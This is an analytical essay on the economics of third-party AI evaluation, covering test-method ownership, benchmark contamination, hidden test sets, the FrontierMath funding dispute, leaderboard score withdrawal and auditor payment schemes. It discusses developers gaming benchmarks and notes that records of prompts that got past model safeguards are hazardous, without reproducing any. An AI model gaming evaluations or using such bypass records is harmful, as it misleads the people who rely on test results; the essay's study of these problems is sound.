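# Evaluation methods in the AI assurance market: private asset or public good

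## Who tests AI systems for others, and what a test method consists of

AI assurance is any work that gives outsiders grounds for trusting, or distrusting, claims about an AI system or the company that developed it. An outsider, such as a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool or an insurer deciding whether to cover a chatbot's mistakes, knows far less about the system than its developer does. Developers test their own systems, and many companies test the systems they use. Third parties, who belong to neither group, do the rest of the testing. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives third parties the jobs of independently verifying that a system is trustworthy and serving firms that lack the skills in house.

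A third-party tester has little to sell except its method and its reputation for using that method well, so whether it should own the method outright is a commercial question as well as a scientific one.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

These four words name different activities, though people in this market often use them loosely. An evaluation tests a system and judges the result. For example, ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, gives an AI model small puzzle games without instructions and records how efficiently the model learns to play them.

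An audit is an independent examination of claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. It may include evaluations, but it usually needs other evidence too. For example, an auditor checking whether a developer followed its own published safety policy must read internal records and interview staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such audits for the companies that build the most capable models. They also observe that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which falls well short of what they mean by an audit.

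Certification is a formal statement, usually with a mark, that something meets a standard. In January 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work. The certificate covers Anthropic's management system and does not establish that any particular Claude model is safe.

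Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent to do its work. Schellman, the assessment firm that issued Anthropic's certificate, held accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body that examines certifiers. Accreditation presupposes some agreement on what competence is, and there is little such agreement in AI assurance. In the UK, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, assurance workers have no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. techUK is a trade association whose members would gain from a better organized profession, but the absence of a professional body is easy enough to check.

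### The suppliers and their income

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could do serious harm. It is funded by donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although developers have given it free access to models and computing credits. Even a tester that is financially independent of a developer may need its permission to see non-public information. Brundage and colleagues write that developers typically grant this access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

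Startups backed by venture capital spend investors' money at first and later depend on fees from the companies they test or certify. Some sell simulated attacks on AI models. The AI Underwriting Company combines certification with insurance and wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Investors expect these startups to become much more valuable, and a method that competitors cannot easily copy is one of the few things that could make them so.

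Accounting firms and security assessors were in business long before the current AI models. They charge for each engagement, and the company being audited normally pays. Many of them work to criteria that someone else wrote, as Schellman does with ISO/IEC 42001, so their private assets are more likely to be working procedures, trained staff and an established name. The drawback of having the audited company pay is that it can look for the assessor most likely to please it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

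Taxes fund the government institutes that test AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, tests advanced models, often before their release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work inside the US Department of Commerce. Neither has to earn a return on its methods, but they have security reasons to withhold some of them, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Academics and civil society groups also test AI systems, mostly with grants or donations. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* counts such independent researchers as assurance providers, alongside firms that charge a fee.

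### The size of the market

The latest official UK figures, from DSIT's 2025 roadmap, are about 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. (Gross value added is the value of what firms produce, less the value of the goods and services they use up in producing it.) Both figures come from an earlier DSIT study, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which combined a large industry survey, expert interviews and an economic analysis that DSIT commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics.

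The count includes every firm that supplies AI assurance goods or services, but only 84 of the 524 specialize in assurance. BCS's *What is AI assurance*, an explainer from the British professional body for computing, attributes about £360 million of the £1.01 billion to those 84 firms and estimates that all 524 together employ around 12,572 people. DSIT adds that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market. The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of independent testing, and an even worse measure of the few organizations that test the most advanced models.

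For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found that the country's whole AI sector had 5,862 firms and £11.8 billion of gross value added. Assurance would come to about a twelfth of that if the two studies used the same criteria for what to count, but they may not have, because different consultancies carried them out.

The forecasts warrant more caution. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects that the market will grow to £6.53 billion by 2035 if the growth of the last five years continues. DSIT's roadmap uses a higher figure of over £18.8 billion, which assumes that barriers to AI adoption fall. The first projection implies growth of about 18% a year for eleven years, and the second about 30%. The larger figure appears in a minister's foreword to a plan for promoting the industry, so it is better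 read as an ambition than a prediction.

### The parts of a method

An evaluation method is everything a tester needs to run a test and judge its result. Partnership on AI separates the criteria for judging a system from the processes, tools and metrics that assessors apply. A finer division is more useful for questions of ownership. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, illustrates this division.

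Criteria are the written requirements a tester uses to judge a system or company. In a certification standard, they are the clauses a company must satisfy. In ARC-AGI-3, the criterion is closer to a research question about whether an AI agent can learn an unfamiliar environment as efficiently as a person can. The procedure sets what happens during the test, including how much the system may know. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 is not told the goal and has to discover it by acting.

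Test items are the questions, tasks or attack prompts used in a test, which in this case are the games. Anyone can play 25 of them on ARC Prize's website, but ARC Prize withholds other games from the public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that on its earlier puzzle sets, ARC Prize reported record scores only for non-public tasks. One reason was contamination, which happens when a test loses value because a model has been trained on its items or answers.

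The tools and test setup include the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how much of the earlier interaction it can still see (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

Scoring turns behavior into a result. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded, for each level of each game, the median number of actions among the players who finished. A model's score depends on how its action count compares with that median, so a model that solves every level by blind trial and error will score worse than one that works out the rules.

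The remaining two parts, expert judgment and accumulated results, are harder to put in a document. Expert judgment covers decisions that no rule settles in advance, such as whether a strange result reflects the model or a fault in the test. Accumulated results are the scores, logs and known failures from earlier tests, and a new score means little without them. Both are harder for a competitor to copy than a published procedure, because they depend on years of case files and the people who learned from them.

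One organization can make some of these parts public and keep others private. ARC Prize publishes its testing software, its testing policy and some of its games, but withholds the games that count for the official score. Classifying ARC-AGI-3 as a whole as either public or private would therefore be too coarse.

### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. The main difference between the two runs was the model's memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores, and ARC Prize lists the 100% among its own results.

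ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about a predecessor with a similar gap, describes the two setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the record grows too long, condenses the older material, a technique called compaction. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, while its adapted score never fell below 96.7%.

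The second setup came out of a dispute. In July 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's staff studied its attempts and found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an evident interest in the higher number, but its diagnosis was specific, and ARC Prize's own later runs support it.

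The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the response of François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He accepted general settings that the developer offers to all its customers, but not software made to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue," but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. By September ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labeled.

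A customer who will use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's own products, with their memory features switched on, learns more from the 100% score. Someone comparing companies has reason to prefer a common interface, although it is not quite neutral if it discards something that one company's models rely on. The choice of score can change the ranking. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, by Faisal's account, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's main list of results, which appears to use the adapted score wherever there is one, GPT-6.2 is first with 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%.

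A tester could therefore publish its criteria, scoring rule and every test item, yet leave readers unable to interpret the result because it withheld the setup. ARC Prize withheld the games that counted towards the score but published its software, which allowed OpenAI, the company under test, to find a weakness in the method. If ARC Prize had sold its test as a service without releasing the software, OpenAI would have had much more trouble explaining the 7.8% result.

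### Private, shared or public

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and people cannot easily be excluded from it. Test criteria that anyone may read and apply come close to being a public good. A club good can also be shared without being used up, but its members can exclude others, as several developers could do by keeping a shared collection of attack prompts behind a password.

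A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A testing firm's unpublished scoring rules may qualify, but publishing them permanently ends the protection.

Frontier Economics names "positive externalities" among the barriers that hold the UK market below its potential, meaning that assurance benefits people who do not pay for it. The same may be true of test methods. A firm has less reason to develop a better test if it bears the whole cost and its competitors use the test for free. Secrecy might restore that reason, but it would make the test harder for anyone else to check. Because the parts of a method differ so much, the right balance may differ between test items, criteria and the setup. It remains open which parts should be private, which parts testers should share, and whether the decision should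 rest with the firm that developed the method, the auditee that pays for its use, or a public body acting for the people who rely on the result.

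## Whether an evaluation method is a public good

A public good is non-rival and non-excludable. Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, included only what is now called non-rivalry, meaning that one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions" from anyone else's. Richard Musgrave added non-excludability a few years later. National defense has both properties. A film in a cinema is non-rival but excludable, which makes it a club good. Fish in the sea are rival, because every catch leaves fewer fish, and non-excludable, because it is hard to keep boats out. Economists call such goods common resources.

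A good can change category when law or technology changes. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast, but digital technology lets broadcasters lock out people who have not paid. An evaluation method usually changes category when its owner publishes it, because the owner can then usually no longer exclude others from using it.

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, Buchanan (1965) observed that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness" and asked how many people should share a given good, instead of sorting goods into public and private at the outset. In one of his examples, a swimming pool, each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. The club has reached its best size when the saving from one more member equals the loss from crowding. A good is private if the best size is one person and close to public if the best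 size is enormous. This approach suits evaluation methods because the best number of users differs so much from one part of a method to another.

### Criteria, tools and judgment

Written criteria come closest to a pure public good. One auditor's use of a clause doesn't limit another's. A standards body can charge for the document, as ISO does for ISO/IEC 42001, but copyright protects the wording and not the requirement. Once the text is in circulation, the body has limited power to stop others from using the requirements.

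Procedures and scoring rules are similar. ARC Prize's practice of comparing a model's action count with the human median would work equally well for a competitor. If a scoring rule is published, a developer may learn to satisfy it without improving at what it was supposed to measure. But when a criterion describes what customers actually want, such as prompt reporting of security incidents, a developer that aims to meet it is doing what the criterion was meant to encourage.

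Testing software is also non-rival, apart from the computing power needed to run it, and its owner can sell licenses or give it away. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes an evaluation of AI systems in mental health whose developers chose to make it open source. They argue that openness makes it harder for any single organization to game the test. Openness could plausibly make the test fairer between AI developers, but if all of them can study it equally well, all of their scores may be too high.

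Expert judgment is a private good, because an hour that a specialist spends checking one company's results is unavailable to anyone else. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) examines pay data from micro1, which supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the most difficult quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. Since micro1 sells this labor, and much of the work is not test design, the figures are better evidence that difficult judgment is expensive than that good test designers are scarce.

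Accumulated results are harder to share than software but easier to share than judgment. Anyone can copy a log file without loss to its owner, but the owner may have promised the developer confidentiality, and a reader who was not present for a run may not understand what went wrong in it.

### Test items wear out

Test items are the hard case. Esposito and Zhang call a well-designed benchmark for the most advanced models a public good, "non-excludable and non-rival once used as a public standard." Their own mathematical model fits this description badly. In the model, an item's power to distinguish between good and less good models is

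d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because an item that every model solves, or that none can, does not separate them. The remaining term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures exposure, meaning how far developers or their models can already predict the item. At an exposure of 0.8, an item of ideal difficulty retains only a fifth of its power. The validity of the whole benchmark is the weighted sum of its items' power, and the variance of the random noise in the scores is proportional to one over validity squared. If validity halves, that variance quadruples.

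Items therefore wear out in two ways, and only the second makes the good rival. As models improve, an item becomes too easy whether or not anyone has used it. Items also wear out through exposure, which users cause. If one developer contaminates a model with test items, even by accident, the test becomes less informative for everyone else. Published items are thus more like fish in the sea than like national defense, because anyone may use them and some uses deplete them.

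If the owner keeps the items private, they become a club good with a severe crowding problem. Each new member helps pay for the items but is also one more organization that could leak them. The best club could have only a handful of testers, or just one, whereas the best club for written criteria includes everyone who might want to apply them.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping test items confidential while they are in use and publishing the procedures around them. In their model, disclosing items lowers validity, while disclosing procedures raises it by making the tester more accountable. They assume both effects, so the model states the argument clearly but isn't independent evidence for it.

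Keeping items secret does not guarantee a more useful score either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Each developer had a level of ability in six areas, including coding, safety and communication. Each benchmark weighted these areas differently, and each group of customers had its own needs. When the simulated evaluator withheld its items and weights, the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few, depending on which abilities the withheld version gave more credit for. The researchers set the customers' needs by hand and offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses. The mechanism is plausible, though, because secrecy stops developers from training on the test but cannot correct a test that measures the wrong abilities.

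### Why firms may build too few tests

Even when a method costs nothing to share, somebody has to pay to develop it. The argument that firms will invest too little has four premises: (1) a good test benefits many people besides the firm that builds it; (2) the builder cannot charge most of them; (3) a firm builds a test only if its own gain covers the cost; and (4) nobody else makes up the difference. If all four hold, some tests worth more than they cost will never be built.

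Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suite of tests costs $2 million to build and would be worth $0.5 million to each of ten assurance firms. A firm that built it alone and could not charge the others would lose $1.5 million, so no firm would build it alone. Together, the ten firms would gain $3 million after paying for the suite, or $0.3 million each if they split the cost equally. But each firm would gain the full $0.5 million if the other nine paid, and if every firm holds back for this reason, nobody builds the suite.

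Esposito and Zhang express the same idea with a parameter α, the share of a benchmark's social value that its builder captures. Society gains from further investment until the last dollar spent brings only a dollar of benefit. A private builder stops earlier, when α times the benefit from the last dollar equals a dollar. In the example, α is 0.1 because the builder receives $0.5 million of the $5 million benefit. Their proof requires only that α be less than 1, so it shows that private builders invest too little, but not by how much.

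Ten firms may be few enough to solve the problem themselves. According to *James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021), Buchanan thought that members of a small group adapt to one another's behavior and often cooperate without the state, especially if they can exclude those who do not pay. The example gives this some support. If five firms shared the bill, each would gain $0.1 million, but if one left, the other four would only break even. Each firm could therefore reasonably fear that leaving would end the project. Samuelson was less hopeful, because he expected people to understate how much they wanted a shared good in order to pay less for it.

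Buchanan's answer also covers only the ten firms. Hospitals, insurers and members of the public also benefit from better tests, and there are too many of them to negotiate a deal. So a test suite that is worth building only if their benefits count would still not get built.

Premise (2) fails if the builder can keep others out and sell access. Nine licenses at $0.4 million each would bring in $3.6 million, which more than covers the cost and leaves every buyer slightly better off. But a university group that would gain only $50,000 from the suite would go without, even though giving it access would cost almost nothing. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, regarded this as a general feature of knowledge. The owner must charge to recover the investment, and to the extent that the owner succeeds, people underuse the knowledge.

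### Why they may build too many similar ones

The power to exclude can also lead firms to build too many suites. Suppose the ten firms keep their suites secret, and any firm without one loses clients worth $2 million to its competitors. A suite is then worth $2.5 million to each firm: $0.5 million from better testing and $2 million from the clients it keeps. All ten therefore build one. No firm then wins clients from another, and together they have spent $20 million on testing benefits worth $5 million. They are $15 million worse off than if none had built a suite, whereas a single shared suite would have left them $3 million better off.

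How much of the extra $18 million is wasted depends on what the firms spent it on. If ten firms each write similar software to connect a model to a test, most of that work is duplication. Ten independently written collections of test items are more useful than one, because a leak from one leaves the others intact and agreement between them is stronger evidence than a single score. Arrow wanted a wide variety of studies early in a line of research, when nobody can tell which approach is best, and AI testing is arguably still at that stage. But he also thought researchers should base each further step on all the available information. Firms with secret test suites cannot do this, so several may keep making a mistake that one has already discovered.

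### Arrow's paradox

Licensing a method would avoid much of this duplication if buyers could judge its value before buying it. Arrow explained that they often cannot, because a buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost."

A startup might offer to sell an insurer a secret method for predicting which AI agents will leak customer data. The insurer asks to see the method before paying. If the startup refuses, the insurer has to guess what the method is worth. If the startup agrees, the insurer can decline the offer and use the method anyway.

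The paradox depends on weak property rights. Arrow noted that the problem would disappear if sellers could control how information is used after they reveal it. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law provide some of that control, but he doubted that any law could provide all of it, because using information tends to reveal part of it and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Similarly, an AI tester who sends secret prompts to a model running on the developer's computers reveals them to the developer.

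Inspection is even more awkward for test items. A software seller can at least offer a demonstration, but a developer considering buying test items could train a model on the ones it inspects, so a free sample may use up part of the product.

Testing firms can sidestep the paradox by selling clients a report without showing them the method. The client must still judge the report's quality. Arrow suggested that a buyer in this position may go by the average value of similar information in the past, which here means relying on the reputation of the firm or of the whole trade. A new firm with an unusually good method may therefore be unable to charge more than a mediocre competitor, so it has less reason to develop the method.

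### Paying auditors whose quality is hard to see

A government that wants better AI audits faces the same difficulty if it cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) compares ways of paying auditors in this situation using evolutionary game theory, in which participants tend to copy whatever behavior has worked well for their peers.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must work with an auditor. The auditor first decides whether to invest in high-quality methods. The company can see that choice, but the government cannot. The company then decides whether to develop its system safely. Cutting corners is faster but risks a disaster. A company can follow one of three strategies: always develop safely, never develop safely, or develop safely only when its auditor is high-quality. In the main example, a high-quality auditor catches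 an unsafe company 60% of the time and a low-quality auditor never does. Good auditing costs money that clients do not repay, so before any government payment a high-quality auditor loses 1 unit while a low-quality auditor breaks even.

One policy is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. With the paper's bounty of 1.2 units, a high-quality auditor expects to earn 0.72 from an unsafe company, which does not cover its cost of 1. A larger bounty would cover the cost, but only until companies learned to behave safely when facing a high-quality auditor. That auditor would then earn no bounties, so auditors would stop investing and unsafe development would return.

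Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor 1.2 units per company and taking the money back if the auditor misses unsafe behavior that later comes to light. When companies behave safely only under good auditors, a high-quality auditor now ends up with 0.2 units, while a low-quality auditor loses its payment and is left with nothing. Investing in quality is profitable because the auditor's income no longer depends on having unsafe companies to catch. The payment only has to exceed the profit gap between bad and good auditing, which is 1 unit here. It would have to be larger if low-quality auditors caught some unsafe companies, and by the paper's formula it would have to exceed about 1.33 units if they caught half.

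The result is not completely stable even within the model. If companies become safe regardless of who audits them, low-quality auditors also keep the payment and earn more than high-quality ones. Standards then slip, and some companies start neglecting safety again. The scheme also does little where companies would be unsafe under any auditor, because a high-quality auditor then loses its payment too often to cover its costs.

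Other limits matter more in practice. The benefits were weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50, and only a few companies develop the most advanced models. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, but Bova et al. expect that it would if the model included competition between auditors. The model also leaves out developers secretly rewarding their auditors for favorable reports, and Bova et al. acknowledge that private auditors may not want a business in which one missed failure could ruin them.

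The government has to find the failures that auditors missed. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) presents a related model in which regulators choose whether to do this, since they too can save money by being less thorough.

Existing schemes only partly resemble the model. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire a third party every year for an independent audit. This matches the model's mandatory audits but not its government payments. A Connecticut pilot lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes such schemes because the developers would typically choose and pay the IVO. An auditor in that position may earn more by being lenient, and the model's payment would also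 have to outweigh that incentive.

Each auditor in the model pays for its own quality and cannot benefit from another's work, so the model does not directly cover who should own a method. But when Bova et al. set the profit gap between good and bad auditing to zero, high-quality auditing became the norm. This suggests an advantage of sharing, because a good method that every auditor could use for free would narrow that gap and reduce the payment needed. Skilled staff would still be expensive, and someone would have to develop the method first.

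### Evaluators who publish anyway

Evaluators already give away a great deal, including ARC Prize's testing software and VERA-MH. If free riding were as damaging as the ten-firm example implies, it is unclear why anyone would have made them.

Part of the answer is that donors pay for much of this work. METR, for instance, relies on donations, and a donation that pays for a free method has the same economic effect as a government grant. In these cases premise (4) is false, because somebody did make up the difference. Arrow himself pointed out that universities, governments and private individuals had always carried out most basic research, and that motives other than money mattered a good deal.

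Outside funding for evaluations appears limited. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that developers had carried out 68% themselves. The same few outside evaluators recurred across developers, and their funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, in some cases including the developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe a small number of specialized private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, alongside a few government agencies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It argues for a new fund, so one would expect it to stress the shortage, but the concentration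 of funders makes the worry about unpredictability reasonable.

The objection is stronger where one organization has enough at stake to pay for everyone. If a single firm in the example valued the suite at $3 million, it would build the suite even if the other nine used it for free. OpenAI's published analysis of the ARC-AGI-3 setup is a somewhat similar case. OpenAI did the work because it wanted a fairer score for its own model, and everyone else learned about the flaw without paying. Publicity can also make a free release worthwhile.

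But an organization that pays for a test in its own interest also chooses what to test. Esposito and Zhang expect companies to produce too few independent benchmarks and too many that make their own products look good, for example by leaving out tasks on which they do badly. The volume of free material is therefore weak evidence against under-investment. The tests most likely to be missing are those that no donor has thought to fund and whose results no developer would welcome, and nobody can tell how many of those there are by counting published tests.

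## Reasons to keep test material secret

Evaluators have four main reasons for keeping part of a method secret. Developers could train their models on the test, and some test material could help people do serious harm. The company being audited may have shared information in confidence. A competitor could also copy the method and take the evaluator's clients.

Unlike the other reasons for secrecy, the last one applies mainly to evaluators that have competitors. An evaluator without any would still have to hide its questions from developers, keep weapons knowledge away from criminals and honor its promises to clients, but it would have little cause to worry about imitators. Asking whether an evaluator would still need the secret if it had no competitors helps to test its stated reasons, because an evaluator that is protecting its income can easily cite contamination or security instead, and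 may sincerely believe it.

### Contamination and gaming

Test material can contaminate training data accidentally, because developers train models on much of the public internet, or deliberately. Either way, evaluators have a reason to hide test items and their answers. They have less reason to hide scoring rules that reward only the quality under test, and little reason to hide the software that runs the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, but auditors can often do this by changing the test items and leaving the criteria public.

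This reason for secrecy no longer applies once the test items go out of use. The evaluator can then publish them, and outsiders can check whether the questions and answers were sound. An evaluator that never releases old items needs another reason, such as that it writes new items from the same templates.

The cleanest way to measure contamination is to write new items as difficult as the old ones and see how far scores fall. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, did this in 2024 with more than a thousand new school-level math problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the scores of the most advanced models of the time hardly fell.

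More recent comparisons are less controlled. In 2025 Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro, which tests how well models fix or extend real software. It has 731 tasks from openly published code and 276 from the private code of startups. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. With this many tasks, chance could explain Claude's drop but not GPT-5's. The startups' code may also have been harder to work with. Contamination should have been limited because Scale AI chose public projects whose licenses discourage companies from training on them.

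In a similar comparison on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the original settings and 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize withholds. The public games may be easier. Contamination could explain part of the gap in both tests, but neither test shows how much.

### Split test sets

A common compromise is to publish some items and hide others. ARC Prize divided its earlier puzzle set, ARC-AGI-2, into public, semi-private and private tasks. Researchers can study the public tasks and train on them. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, which run on the developers' own computers, so it has to trust the developers not to keep the tasks they receive. It reserves the private tasks for a contest in which entrants submit their software and the contest host runs it without an internet connection.

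The middle category exists because ARC Prize cannot run a company's most valuable model on its own machines. It therefore cannot test the leading commercial models on the tasks it can protect best.

MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and academics, divides its prompts into a practice set and a hidden set for AILuminate, which tests how often a chatbot gives hazardous answers, such as help with a violent crime. Developers can use the practice prompts to find and fix weaknesses, but MLCommons bases the official grade on the hidden ones. It also withholds the AI model that grades the answers, since a developer could otherwise train a chatbot to get high grades from it.

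Splitting a test into practice items and hidden items has a second benefit if the evaluator assigns the items at random. The two sets are then about equally difficult, so a model that does much better on the practice items has probably learned those items rather than the skill. The evaluator can publish the gap between the two scores without revealing any hidden items. The smallest gap it can detect depends on how many items it hides.

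### FrontierMath and its 50 hidden problems

Access to the hidden items matters as much as their number. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The next month OpenAI reported a record score for its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned only then that OpenAI had paid for them.

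In January 2025, Epoch AI set out its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

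The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use them. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. There is no public evidence that it broke the promise, but outsiders had to take the word of the company whose score was in question.

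Epoch AI kept the problems from the public to prevent contamination, but OpenAI had access to the solutions because it was the paying customer. Protecting the test from contamination would have meant withholding the solutions from every developer, including OpenAI.

Epoch AI intended a holdout set of 50 problems to fix this. OpenAI would own them and receive the questions but not the solutions, so Epoch AI could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. In January 2025 Epoch AI was still finalizing the set, so the set could not yet be used to confirm the o3 score. It would also give only partial protection, because a developer that has the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them or train a model on similar problems.

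Fifty hidden problems can reliably expose only a large inflation of a model's score. If a model solves 60% of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 14 points, so the model's true success rate on such problems could plausibly be between 46% and 74%. If the same model solved 90% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, chance would be unlikely to explain the 30-point gap. If it solved 65%, the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even a real inflation of 15 points would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only about half the time. Epoch AI would have needed about 370 hidden problems to reduce the margin to 5 points, more than OpenAI had commissioned altogether.

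Secrecy also limits how many people can find mistakes. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12. Together these were 42% of the problems, about four times the assumed rate. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. Publishing the problems might have exposed the errors sooner, although few people can check them and fewer would do it unpaid.

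In some subjects, an evaluator can avoid secrecy by asking questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove a statement written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Anyone can read the questions, and there is no answer key to leak. But each problem stops being a fresh test once someone publishes a solution. Also, few of the qualities that customers care about, such as whether a chatbot handles a suicidal user well, have answers that a computer can check.

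### Dangerous knowledge

An evaluator needs detailed questions and an answer key to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The answer key may be more dangerous than anything the model produces. Records of successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards can also be dangerous, because they show which prompts worked.

The risk of misuse is a reason to keep test items, reference answers and logs secret. It seldom justifies withholding the criteria or a summary of the result, since a reader learns nothing about making a weapon from a statement that a model performed better than most trained biologists. Some of this material must stay secret much longer than material withheld to prevent contamination. A prompt that defeats a safeguard becomes less useful once the developer fixes the flaw, although it may still work on other companies' models. A correct answer about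 a pathogen remains dangerous after every developer has trained on it, so the evaluator cannot publish it even after retiring the test.

The danger of releasing test material exists whether or not evaluators compete. Vetted testers could still share a collection under strict security, which would make it a club good with a very small membership. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a particular secret is necessary, because a full explanation might reveal what the evaluator is trying to hide. A government institute with no income at stake could make that judgment more credibly than the firm that wrote the test.

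### Confidential scores on a public leaderboard

A developer may want an outside test of a model before announcing it, without telling competitors that the model exists. The secret in this case belongs to the developer, and it usually needs keeping only until the model goes on sale. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. The drawback is that colleagues outside that group cannot check the work.

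Some developers could choose which of their confidential Chatbot Arena scores became public. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of developers could privately test several variants of a model before release and withdraw scores they did not like. According to Cohere, an AI company where several of the researchers worked, the study's data covered two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025.

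The inquiry began with Cohere's own model in the Chatbot Arena ranking. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Cohere's researchers recall that the site seemed to show their model to voters less often than proprietary ones. They asked the organizers about this in November 2024 and learned during the discussions that some companies were testing variants in private. Cohere stood to gain from a change in the rules, which is a reason to check the researchers' estimates, but the statistical problem is real regardless.

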